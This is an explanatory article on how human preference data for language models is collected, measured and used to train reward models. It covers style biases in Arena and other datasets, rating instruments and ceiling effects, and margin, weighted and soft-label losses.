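Raters across the datasets tended to prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences depended on the setting. Flippant jokes made raters more likely to prefer a response on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. A developer therefore can't measure style preferences once and correct for them everywhere. Raters within a dataset also differed. In Community Alignment, raters overall chose bulleted responses much more often than responses in paragraphs, but Movva and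 colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of raters prefer paragraphs.

The way a dataset's creators produce responses affects which preferences it can reveal. If both responses in every pair use headings, for example, the data can't show whether raters like headings. PRISM's responses came from many models and differed mostly in tone, style and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's had a more uniform style and differed in topic and values. The features that seem to decide close choices are therefore partly the ones that happened to vary between responses.

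The discovered features only partly explain people's preferences. Their predictions had an average AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a reward model that read the full text reached 0.77. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so differences in accuracy could affect the choice less often than in ordinary use.

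A feature can predict choices without causing them. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Raters are unlikely to have rejected them out of hostility to the subject, since about three quarters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the user had asked, so the raters probably rejected these responses because they were irrelevant.

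### Separating style from the strength of a model

The same problem affects public rankings based on users' votes, such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). If a model wins partly because it writes long answers with plenty of bold text, an ordinary Bradley–Terry score gives the model full credit for those wins. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* why OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low.

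A regression can separate the two contributions by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\,(z_{A,k} - z_{B,k}).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of a model, $z_k$ is a style feature of one response, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. A model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. If its longer answers win more often than its shorter ones, the regression attributes part of its success to length. This lowers $\theta$ for models that usually write long answers. The ranking changed when Li and colleagues controlled for length and Markdown formatting.

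*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. An experiment in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) supports including loading time, because participants found responses more thoughtful after waiting 9 or 20 seconds than after waiting 2.

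Controlling for style is useful because developers can otherwise climb a ranking by changing the layout of answers, a weakness that *From Lists to Emojis* documents for Arena. But the adjustment can also remove some credit for substance, for example when a model's answers are longer because they include steps that other models leave out. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with sentiment, since better answers may also tend to have a more positive tone.

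### Is it the length or the content?

Length may correlate with preference because longer answers often contain more of what the user wanted. Two findings fit this explanation, though neither is conclusive because length and content varied together in both datasets. In PRISM, length mattered more when the prompt was long, and a long request usually has more parts to answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that quality scores rose with length only until responses began to repeat themselves. If raters simply preferred longer responses, scores would have kept rising.

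An experiment can isolate the effect of one feature by changing it and keeping the rest the same. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length and correctness of responses, then tested whether participants could answer the question themselves. Participants were most accurate with medium-length responses, and long responses brought no comparable benefit over short ones. However, the study measured accuracy rather than preference, and people might still prefer the long responses that helped them less.

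*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) comes closer to holding content constant by having raters compare human-written scientific texts with language models' paraphrases of them. The raters favoured the paraphrases most clearly for clarity and excitement, but were split on trustworthiness and authenticity. They had no clear preference for a considerable number of texts and preferred the original for many others. Wording can therefore influence a choice when the content is nearly the same, but doesn't always, and a paraphrase changes too many features at once to show which one mattered.

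None of these experiments tested which response people prefer when only length changes. A suitable test would pad the short egg answer to the length of the other without adding the reason for the cold water. If raters still preferred the padded answer to the short one, they would be favoring length itself.

### Breaking a tie or hiding an error

Style can decide a comparison when nothing else separates the responses, but it can also make people choose a response that is substantially worse. The same preference for style affects the result much more when the responses are close in substance. Suppose the worse response has a stylistic advantage worth 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the better response has an advantage in substance worth 0.2, it wins 43 per cent of votes and loses the majority it would have won on substance alone (55 per cent). If its advantage in substance is worth 2, it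 wins 82 per cent, compared with 88 per cent on substance alone.

The arena regressions estimate one effect of style across all pairs, so they can't show how often style decides between equally good answers and how often it leads people to prefer a worse one. Measuring that requires responses whose errors the researchers already know. For *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had a model write answers with deliberate flaws. In the judgments they collected, answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. For most purposes a wrong fact is worse than a grammatical mistake, so style did more here than decide between equally good answers.

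Hosking and colleagues tested whether a response's tone affects how often people notice its factual errors. They gave models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, marked factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample of the responses themselves. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

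| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked only about 60 responses for each of the five kinds of instruction. The crowdworkers' figures probably overstate how much individuals missed. Hosking and colleagues seem to have used the most common verdict on each response, so an error that one rater in four noticed would not count. The instruction also changed more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But that can't explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones. The models date from 2023 and earlier, and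 current models make different mistakes, but the tendency to miss errors in authoritative answers comes from the readers rather than the models.

Many of these raters probably didn't notice the errors, so they weren't necessarily trading accuracy for confidence. A rater who misses a wrong word in an authoritative answer about wiring a plug sees two equally good answers and chooses by tone, even though one is much worse. Some pairs that look close in preference data are probably like this, and the label alone isn't enough to tell them from real ties.

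Clearer instructions to put accuracy first might be enough for raters who knowingly prefer style, but raters who miss the errors need expertise, time or a reliable way to check. Wu and Aji tried scoring accuracy separately from other qualities. This significantly improved the factual accuracy of language models' evaluations but not of crowdworkers', as one would expect if the crowdworkers couldn't see the errors.

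## How are differences in clarity, helpfulness and structure measured?

A rater's overall judgment of two responses doesn't show whether the rater was thinking of accuracy, clarity or layout. Researchers can ask raters for more detail, and how they ask affects which differences they find.

Suppose a user wants to remove limescale from a kettle. Response A is "Half-fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water. Boil it and leave it for an hour. Empty it, then boil fresh water and pour that away." Response B is "Boil fresh water and pour it away at the end. Before that, empty out the equal parts white vinegar and water that you half-filled the kettle with, boiled and left for an hour." Both contain the same facts, and neither uses lists or headings. A is probably a little better because it gives the steps in the order the user has to do them.

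Researchers could compare these responses with any of four instruments:

| Instrument | What the rater sees and does | Resulting number | Smallest difference one rater can record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall choice | Reads both responses and picks the better | Share of votes for each response | Any difference that decides the choice, but not its size |
| Choice for each dimension | Reads both and picks the better for clarity, correctness and so on | Share of votes on each dimension | Any difference that decides the choice on that dimension |
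| Rating for each attribute | Reads a response and scores it, often from 1 to 5 | Average score on each attribute | One point |
| Rubric | Reads a response and answers yes or no to each item | Share of items passed | One item |

### One choice or several

With enough raters, asking which response is better overall can detect a very small difference. If 66 per cent of raters preferred A, about 37 independent votes would be enough to distinguish that from an even split, by the earlier standard that the gap should be twice its standard error. But the votes wouldn't show why raters preferred A. They might have liked its order, its shorter sentences or its more direct opening.

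Asking for a separate choice on each dimension partly measures these differences. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) looked for the dimensions that people already use when they informally test models on their own tasks, a practice called *vibe-testing*. They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of whom used AI tools daily. Correctness was the most common criterion for judging responses (92 per cent), followed by clarity (59 per cent) and fit with the person's own work (41 per cent).

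The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and videos, and grouped the criteria the reviewers mentioned. Their list combines clarity and structure in one entry and has another for *cognitive load*, the mental effort a response demands. Six annotators then chose between responses on seven dimensions, including clarity and cognitive load, and could call a tie. Six people are too few to show how reliable such choices are in general.

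A rater using these dimensions would probably judge the kettle responses equally correct and prefer A for both clarity and cognitive load. These ratings identify the difference more precisely than an overall choice would, but they record it twice. A researcher who counted the dimensions on which the rater preferred each response would put A ahead by two because of a single advantage.

Which response is better can also depend on the reader. Itzhak and colleagues had an LLM judge compare responses on behalf of a described user, one dimension at a time. On the same unmodified coding problems, the judge preferred OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3 per cent of comparisons when judging for a beginner and 91 per cent when judging for an advanced user. These figures come from a model simulating users, and real beginners may have different preferences. Still, instructions that ask which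 response is clearer without saying for whom leave raters to imagine different readers.

### Scoring each response

HelpSteer2, a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2024, is a well-known example of attribute ratings. Its raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- *Helpfulness* is how useful the response is overall for the request.
- *Correctness* is whether it includes the relevant facts and makes no errors.
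- *Coherence* is whether it is consistent and clearly expressed.
- *Complexity* is how much expertise someone would need to write it.
- *Verbosity* is how much detail it gives relative to what the user asked for.

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 datasets, a higher score is better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but not necessarily for complexity and verbosity, because a simple, short answer can be what the user needs. In the later HelpSteer3-Preference data, raters instead compare two responses overall on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means they are about the same.

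Among the HelpSteer2 attributes, coherence covers the order of the kettle instructions. A careful rater would score both responses equally for correctness but might score B lower for coherence. The rater might also score B lower for helpfulness, depending on how much they think a confusing order would hinder the user.

Scoring responses seems harder than choosing between two of them because it requires a stable scale. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback Forensics* that it may be easier to say which of two responses is friendlier than to give friendliness scores that are consistent across many responses. If the same strict rater scores both responses, both will be marked down, which does little harm to the comparison. If different raters score them, the response scored by the stricter rater will look worse than it is.

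Whole-number scores also hide small differences, though less than one might expect. Suppose raters score the clarity of the kettle responses from 1 to 5. Their impressions are independent and normally distributed, with means of 4.1 for A and 3.8 for B and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. If each rater rounds to the nearest whole number, about 48 per cent would give both responses the same score, 38 per cent would score A higher and 14 per cent would score B higher. If raters had to choose the clearer response instead, 66 per cent would pick A.

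The average scores would still differ by 0.29, almost the full 0.3, because the fluctuations push some impressions over the boundary between one score and the next. Detecting the difference would take about 30 raters if each scored both responses, compared with 37 if each chose between them. Raters whose impressions never fluctuated would miss the difference, because they would round both impressions to 4 every time. Under these assumptions, scoring works at least as well as choosing, which is consistent with Dsouza and Kovatchev's finding that comparisons were no more reliable than scores.

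Real raters may disagree by more than the difference in this example. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports agreement between people on several datasets. Experts who scored summaries from 1 to 5 for the SummEval dataset differed by 0.51 points on average, and their scores had a correlation of 0.74. Volunteers who scored the quality of prompts on the same scale differed by 0.84 points, with a correlation of 0.41. If one person scores response A and another scores response B, a gap of 0.3 is therefore almost no evidence that one response is better.

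### When nearly everything gets top marks

When most responses receive the highest score, a scale no longer separates good ones from slightly better ones. A clear example of this *ceiling effect* is SummEval, in which experts scored summaries of news articles on four aspects. One of these, consistency, is whether the summary agrees with the facts in the article. The second column of the table comes from Calderon and colleagues, and the third is calculated from the full distribution of scores they give for each aspect.

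| Aspect | Scores at the top mark | Chance that two randomly chosen summaries get the same score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | 89% | 80% |
| Fluency | 88% | 78% |
| Relevance | 22% | 32% |
| Coherence | 25% | 25% |

If raters used all five scores equally often, two random summaries would get the same score 20 per cent of the time. Coherence scores in the 2021 SummEval dataset come close to that, but fluency and consistency scores are each tied for nearly four fifths of pairs. The top score may be accurate for many of these summaries, since a sentence with no grammatical errors leaves little to improve, but it can't show which of two acceptable sentences reads better. Current models write more fluently than those used in SummEval, so the same scale would probably produce more ties today.

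The kettle example shows how much information a ceiling removes. Suppose raters are more generous and both average impressions rise by one point, to 5.1 and 4.8, but the highest available score is still 5. Response A would get the top score from 88 per cent of raters, about the same share as in SummEval. Two thirds of raters would give both responses the same score, and the difference between the average scores would shrink from 0.29 to 0.16. Detecting it would take about 47 raters instead of 30. If raters chose between the responses directly, the ceiling would have no effect and 37 raters would still be enough.

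Choosing between responses works better than grading each one when the responses are near the top of the scale. Developers could also add higher grades or make the top grade harder to earn, but they would have to anticipate how good responses will become, which a comparison doesn't require.

When most scores are at the top of the scale, a judge that barely distinguishes between responses can also look reliable. A rater who gave every summary a 5 for consistency would match 89 per cent of the experts' scores without reading anything. Calderon and colleagues left out one expert at a time and tested whether a language model's scores were at least as close to the remaining experts' scores as the omitted expert's were. Mistral-7B gave 97 per cent of summaries a 5 for consistency and passed this comparison 87 per cent of the time, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with the experts'.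 GPT-4o gave a 5 to 34 per cent of summaries and passed only 44 per cent of the time, but its correlation with the experts was 0.62.

GPT-4o would be more useful for finding the inconsistent summaries, even though Mistral's scores were usually closer to the experts'. Calderon and colleagues recognise this weakness and propose giving more weight to items with rare scores. When they included four scored examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the top mark for consistency 66 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent. The examples helped it score more like the experts, who rarely gave anything below a 5.

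### One impression, several scores

Separate ratings are only useful if raters judge each attribute separately. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were too closely related to be separate judgments. An officer who thought well of a soldier tended to rate him highly on everything, which psychologists call the *halo effect*.

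A rater annoyed by the order in which response B presents its points might lower its score for correctness as well as coherence, even though responses A and B contain the same facts. The scores would then show a difference in correctness that doesn't exist, and a reward model trained to predict the correctness scores could learn to associate awkward order with factual error. Asking raters to choose the better response on each dimension has the same weakness, because a rater who already prefers A may favor it on every dimension.

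Scores for different qualities can be closely related without a halo effect, since careful writers tend to get both the facts and the order right. When Findeis and colleagues had a language model compare responses on many traits, the response it picked as more factually correct was often also the one it picked as longer, more confident and more structured. They think these associations are often real but that the model's biases may exaggerate them. A halo effect could also have affected PRISM's ratings of perceived qualities, because participants rated only an answer they had already chosen as their favourite.

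The SummEval experts gave the top mark for fluency to 88 per cent of summaries but the top mark for relevance to only 22 per cent, so they evidently didn't just give each summary the same score on all four criteria. These distributions don't rule out the possibility that the experts' overall opinion of a summary raised or lowered all four scores a little.

A more direct test is to change one attribute and keep the others fixed. The kettle pair suits this test because the two responses differ only in their order and the wording it requires. If raters who see A give higher scores for correctness than raters who see B, the extra points must come from something other than the facts. A developer can reduce the problem by having different people rate different attributes, so that no one judges a response's accuracy just after marking it down for its order. This costs more, and each person will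 still form an overall impression while reading.

### Yes-or-no checks

A rubric narrows the rater's task. For the kettle question, the rater might check whether the response specifies equal parts vinegar and water, says to boil the mixture and leave it for an hour, and says to boil fresh water afterwards. Both responses pass all three checks, so the rubric doesn't distinguish between them. A vague fourth check, such as "Is the response clear?", might not help, because many raters would consider both responses clear enough.

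A more specific fourth check would be whether the response gives the steps in the order the user does them. Response A would score 4 out of 4 and response B 3 out of 4, and hardly any raters would disagree. A well-chosen check can therefore turn a slight preference into a nearly unanimous answer.

But the size of the difference depends on the rest of the rubric. The order of the steps is worth 25 percentage points in a rubric with four equally weighted items, and 5 in one with 20. Neither number measures how much the order matters to someone with a dirty kettle. Whoever writes the rubric decides how much each quality counts by choosing the items and their weights, and any quality they forget to include doesn't affect the score.

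In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues examined, experts assessed responses to posts by queer teenagers using ten questions about less factual qualities, such as whether the response validates the writer's feelings. They could answer "yes", "partially", "no" or "irrelevant", and the instructions explained what each answer meant for each question. On the question about inclusiveness, the default was "yes" unless something in the response suggested otherwise. A default like this speeds up rating but can cause a ceiling effect, because two responses that raise no objection will get the same answer.

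Agreement figures don't show that rubrics are more reliable than choices. The table gives how often two people gave the same answer, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

| Task | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between two chatbot conversations, with ties allowed | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Ten questions about responses to queer teenagers | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Yes-or-no questions about how climate articles frame their subject | 0.79 | 0.57 |

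The two sets of questions produced slightly better agreement, but the materials and raters also differed, so the format may have had no effect. Agreement also varies between questions, which an overall average doesn't show. Raters will agree far more on "Does the response mention vinegar?" than on "Does the response validate the writer's feelings?"

### Measuring structure across a whole dataset

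All four instruments can measure a difference between two particular responses. A developer may also want to know how often responses in a dataset differ in structure, and whether raters prefer more structured responses. Findeis and colleagues designed the software toolkit Feedback Forensics to answer such questions.

The toolkit uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in their main experiments, to compare the two responses in each pair on 40 traits. One of these is having "more structured formatting". For each trait the model picks one response, both or neither. The *relevance* of a trait is the share of pairs in which it picks one response over the other:

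$$\text{relevance} = \frac{n_{\text{one response picked}}}{n_{\text{all pairs}}}.$$

Within those pairs, the researchers compare the model's picks with the human raters' preferences, leaving out ties. If the two match in a proportion $p$ of cases, agreement beyond chance is

$$\kappa = \frac{p - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2p - 1.$$

The *strength* of the trait is its relevance multiplied by $\kappa$. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means raters tend to prefer responses with more of the trait. These are the results for structured formatting, with the third column calculated from $\kappa$.

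| Dataset | Relevance | Raters preferred the more structured response | $\kappa$ | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 0.47 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Arena | 0.71 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| PRISM | 0.20 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.09 |

When one answer was more structured than the other, PRISM's participants preferred it almost as often as MultiPref's raters did and more often than Arena's users. Structure still has its lowest strength in PRISM because the answers there rarely differed in structure. Arena's answers differed in structure frequently, but its users had a weaker preference for the more structured one. Predicting the choice in a particular pair requires $\kappa$, while strength describes how much the trait accounts for across the dataset.

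Multiplying $\kappa$ by relevance gives traits that rarely apply a low strength. In the Arena data, being more offensive had a $\kappa$ of 0.74, the highest of any trait, but it applied to only 70 of 10,000 pairs. Its strength was therefore 0.005, and training on this data would rarely reward offensiveness. Unlike the regressions in the previous section, these calculations don't hold length constant, so some of the apparent preference for structure may be a preference for length.

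As with ties, people often agree on which response has more of a trait but not on whether the difference is relevant enough to record. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Arena pairs by hand. They agreed on whether structured formatting was relevant in 73 per cent of pairs, and when both thought it was, they picked the same response 92 per cent of the time. Across ten traits, average agreement beyond chance was 0.34 for relevance and 0.60 for the choice of response.

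The wording of a trait also affects how often a model rates it as relevant. Gemini rated "more verbose" as relevant to 96 per cent of Arena pairs but "more concise" as relevant to only 47 per cent, although one would expect the longer response to be the less concise one. A likely reason is that when both responses are long, one can be more verbose without the other seeming concise.

To check whether the results depend on which model does the labelling, Findeis and colleagues had both Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 label pairs of responses, each with one from a newer model and one from GPT-4o. For GPT-5.1, the two sets of labels gave almost the same strength for structured formatting, −0.63 and −0.64, but 0.03 and 0.63 for casual language. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, even the formatting strengths differed, at 0.19 and 0.47. One model therefore seems fairly safe for measuring large differences in layout,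 but a second model or a person needs to confirm small differences and those in vaguer traits such as casualness.

The toolkit's standard traits would miss the difference between the kettle responses. The structured formatting trait refers to visible layout. Neither response has any, so the labelling model should label the pair "neither", which would only lower the trait's relevance. A researcher interested in the order of ideas would have to add it as a trait, which the toolkit allows, and check by hand that the model can detect it.

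## How can a reward model learn from the strength of a preference?

Raters can report a good deal about a pair, but the usual way of training a reward model uses only which response they chose. Let $d$ be the reward difference, here the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The *loss*, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$\ell(d) = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

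Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(d)$ is the probability of the recorded choice. The loss is close to zero if the reward model gave that choice a high probability, and large if it gave it a low one. Each label changes the scores in proportion to the gradient of the loss:

$$\ell'(d) = -\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr).$$

The minus sign means that training increases the difference. The size of this push, $1-\sigma(d)$, is the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.45 at a difference of 0.2, 0.12 at 2 and less than 0.01 at 5. Once the model scores the preferred response far above the other, the pair has almost no further effect on training.

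### One label for a divided vote

Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about boiling an egg, and 55 prefer the one that gives the reason for the cold water. Their labels push that answer's relative score up, and the other 45 push it down. When the difference is 0.2, each upward push is 0.45 and each downward push is 0.55. Since 55 × 0.45 equals 45 × 0.55, the pushes cancel. The average loss is lowest at

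$$d = \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20,$$

so with enough votes the plain loss recovers the strength of the preference without anyone having to state it.

However, the loss falls only from 0.693 per label when the two answers have equal scores to 0.688 at the best score difference. For a pair on which raters split 73 to 27, the reduction is about 22 times as large. A reward model can therefore give both answers in a close pair the same score with almost no increase in loss.

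Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the loss keeps falling however large the difference grows, whether the label is for the egg or for the wire in the plug. The model can still arrive at a difference of 0.20 if it treats many similar pairs alike, because their labels will disagree. If it memorises each pair instead, those disagreements don't stop the differences from growing.

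Suppose a reward model memorises 100 close pairs, each with one label and a true split of 55 to 45, and scores every recorded winner 3 points above the other response. Its training loss would be only 0.05, but its average loss on labels from new raters would be 1.53, more than twice what it would be if the model scored the two responses in each pair equally. It would predict the new raters' choices 50.5 per cent of the time, while being as confident about these pairs as about the wire.

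Developers limit memorisation by stopping training early. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) describes training reward models for a single pass over the data because longer training could lead to overfitting. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that training for more than one pass drastically increased the loss on held-out pairs. But stopping early doesn't give the model information about which pairs were close.

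### A margin for stronger preferences

Meta's raters chose a response and then called it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The researchers put this label into the loss as a margin $m$:

$$\ell(d) = -\log \sigma(d - m).$$

The chosen response's score now has to exceed the rejected response's by more than $m$ before the push falls below one half. From the strongest label to the weakest, the margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in the small version and 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the large version. The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with the rater's choice on held-out pairs.

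| Labelled strength | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The strength of the preference affects accuracy far more than the choice of loss does. On safety data, the accuracy of Meta's separate safety model also falls, from 94.3 per cent on the strongest preferences to 55.3 per cent on the weakest. Low accuracy on the weakest preferences doesn't prove that the models missed real differences, because if raters split 55 to 45 on a typical "negligibly better" pair, a perfect model would match only 55 per cent of their individual labels.

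The margin itself changes average accuracy by half a percentage point or less. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches, so the standard error of each average is probably at least 0.4 points, although testing the models on the same pairs makes the comparison between them somewhat more precise. The paper reports that the large margin made the model less accurate on the closest pairs, but the drop from 54.5 to 54.3 per cent could easily be due to chance.

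A margin also changes what the scores mean. If raters split 90 to 10 on a pair and all call their choice significantly better, the plain loss is lowest when the scores differ by 2.2. With a margin of 3, it is lowest when they differ by 5.1, which the Bradley–Terry formula would convert to a 99 per cent preference. For the egg pair, a margin of 1 moves the difference with the lowest loss from 0.20 to 0.37. This fits the finding by Meta's researchers that margins pushed the scores apart into two groups, especially when the margins were large. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift.

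Meta dropped the margin a year later because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less as the amount of data grew. The researchers also filtered out "samples with similar responses". In *Llama 2*, "similar" describes pairs with a weak stated preference, so this filter probably removed many pairs that were close in quality but worded quite differently. Yet these pairs had become more common as the models improved, since raters more often had to compare two good answers.

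### Counting strong preferences more than once

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues put the strength outside the logarithm, as a weight:

$$\ell(d) = -m\log\sigma(d).$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Giving a "much better" label a weight of 3 is like including it in the data three times. If every label on a pair has the same weight, the best difference is still the logarithm of the odds. But if the 55 raters who like the longer egg answer call it "better" and the other 45 call theirs "slightly better", the best difference rises from 0.20 to log(110/45), or 0.89.

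The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The model scored 91.5 per cent with both the plain and margin losses, and 92.7 with the weighted loss. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores, the results were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7 respectively. They chose learning rates and checkpoints by RewardBench score, so differences of about a point are not strong evidence that one loss is better than another.

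The training data also contained few contested pairs. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded the result. They discarded pairs whose three ratings differed by more than two points, and the 22 per cent of pairs whose average rounded to zero. In every remaining pair, those three raters must have preferred the same response. "Slightly better" in this dataset therefore means a small preference that several people share, which is more informative than one rater's "slightly better".

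Position also affected slight preferences more than stronger ones. In the dataset before the final filter, the second response won 56 per cent of the slight preferences and 52 per cent of the stronger ones. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters favoured the response they read last. If the second responses were better, they should have won at least as large a share of the stronger preferences, so reading order seems the more likely cause.

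### Soft labels

Margins and weights both keep pushing the difference up, however large it already is. A *soft label* sets a target instead. The developer replaces the certain label with a probability $p$ that the chosen response is better:

$$\ell(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

The loss is lowest when the reward difference $d$ satisfies $\sigma(d) = p$, and training reduces $d$ if it is larger than this. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical targets for four levels of strength. A target of 0.65 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.62.

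The next table compares the losses on two pairs. The egg pair is labeled "slightly better" and has a current reward difference of 0.2, a margin of 1, a weight of 1 and a soft target of 0.65. The wire pair has the strongest label, a current reward difference of 2, a margin of 3, a weight of 3 and a soft target of 0.95. The recorded choice is correct in both pairs.

| Type of loss | Egg pair: loss | Egg pair: push | Wire pair: loss | Wire pair: push |
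| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 1.17 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Weighted | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Soft label | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Under the plain loss, the push from the egg label is almost four times as strong as the push from the wire label, although 45 per cent of raters would disagree with the egg label. The margin enlarges both pushes and makes them nearly equal. Weighting triples the push from the wire pair and does not change the push from the egg pair. Of these methods, only soft labels weaken the push from the unreliable egg label.

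Soft labels can weaken a preference too much. Suppose 100 raters split 55 to 45 on the egg pair, all say "slightly better", and the developer softens each of their labels to 0.65. The average target is then 0.515, and the score difference that best fits the labels falls from 0.20 to 0.06. The split between raters already reflects the uncertainty, so softening each label counts it twice. A soft label is more appropriate when it summarises several raters' votes and uses their vote share as the target. When a pair has only one label, softening it prevents extreme scores but may hide small differences.

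### Estimating strength from models or votes

Many datasets don't label the strength of each preference. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, estimated it by training ten reward models on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic conversations, with the data in a different order each time. They calculated strength as the reward for the chosen response minus the reward for the rejected one, averaged across the ten models. This average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so on average the models gave the rejected response a higher reward even after training on that label.

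In one pair with a strength near zero, the user had asked for help planning an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for. In another pair, with an estimated strength of −5.86, the rater had supposedly preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test.

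The researchers then had GPT-4 label held-out pairs. It agreed with the original label on 96 per cent of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54 per cent of those nearest zero and 16 per cent of those with the lowest. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the lowest two tenths had accuracy below chance, and those trained on the next two had accuracy of about 50 per cent, so they learned almost nothing from single hard labels on these close pairs.

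To fix this, they used $\sigma(\text{estimated strength})$ as a soft label, which reverses the labels that the ten models disagree with. They report more stable reinforcement learning and better final responses. However, ten models trained on the same data may share the same biases. If all ten overrate long answers, the method will reverse the labels of raters who rightly preferred a short one, and evaluation with GPT-4 may not reveal the error if GPT-4 also favors long answers. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also sets the margin using a reward model's confidence instead of human strength labels, so it has the same weakness.

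Agreement between raters is a more independent sign of strength. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, turned $n$ votes into a margin between 0 and 1:

$$m = \frac{\left|\,k - n/2\,\right|}{n/2},$$

where $k$ is the number of votes for one of the responses. A unanimous vote gives 1 and an even split gives 0. Collecting ten human votes per pair was too expensive, so they sampled ten verdicts from a Llama 3 model. They tested the result on 150 pairs, for which three people had estimated how many users out of ten would prefer each response.

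The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for questions with several good answers, and stayed at 0.80 for questions with only one. For 26 pairs of paraphrases it rose from 0.63 to 0.65. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent interval around that 0.63 is about 0.3 to 0.8, so the change is no evidence of improvement. Ten verdicts from one language model may also be unanimous where people are divided. A margin of zero gives the plain loss, so this method doesn't reduce the influence of contested pairs on training.

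Leaving out contested pairs can also reduce a reward model's accuracy. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained separate reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs of summaries, with each pair judged by several people: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set with a spread of agreement, and a random sample. Training on the spread gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs, and training on the lowest-agreement pairs gave clearly the worst.

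The models also differed in which qualities they had learned. The next table shows how well each model's scores matched the order of the SummEval experts' ratings, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency with the facts | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
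| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

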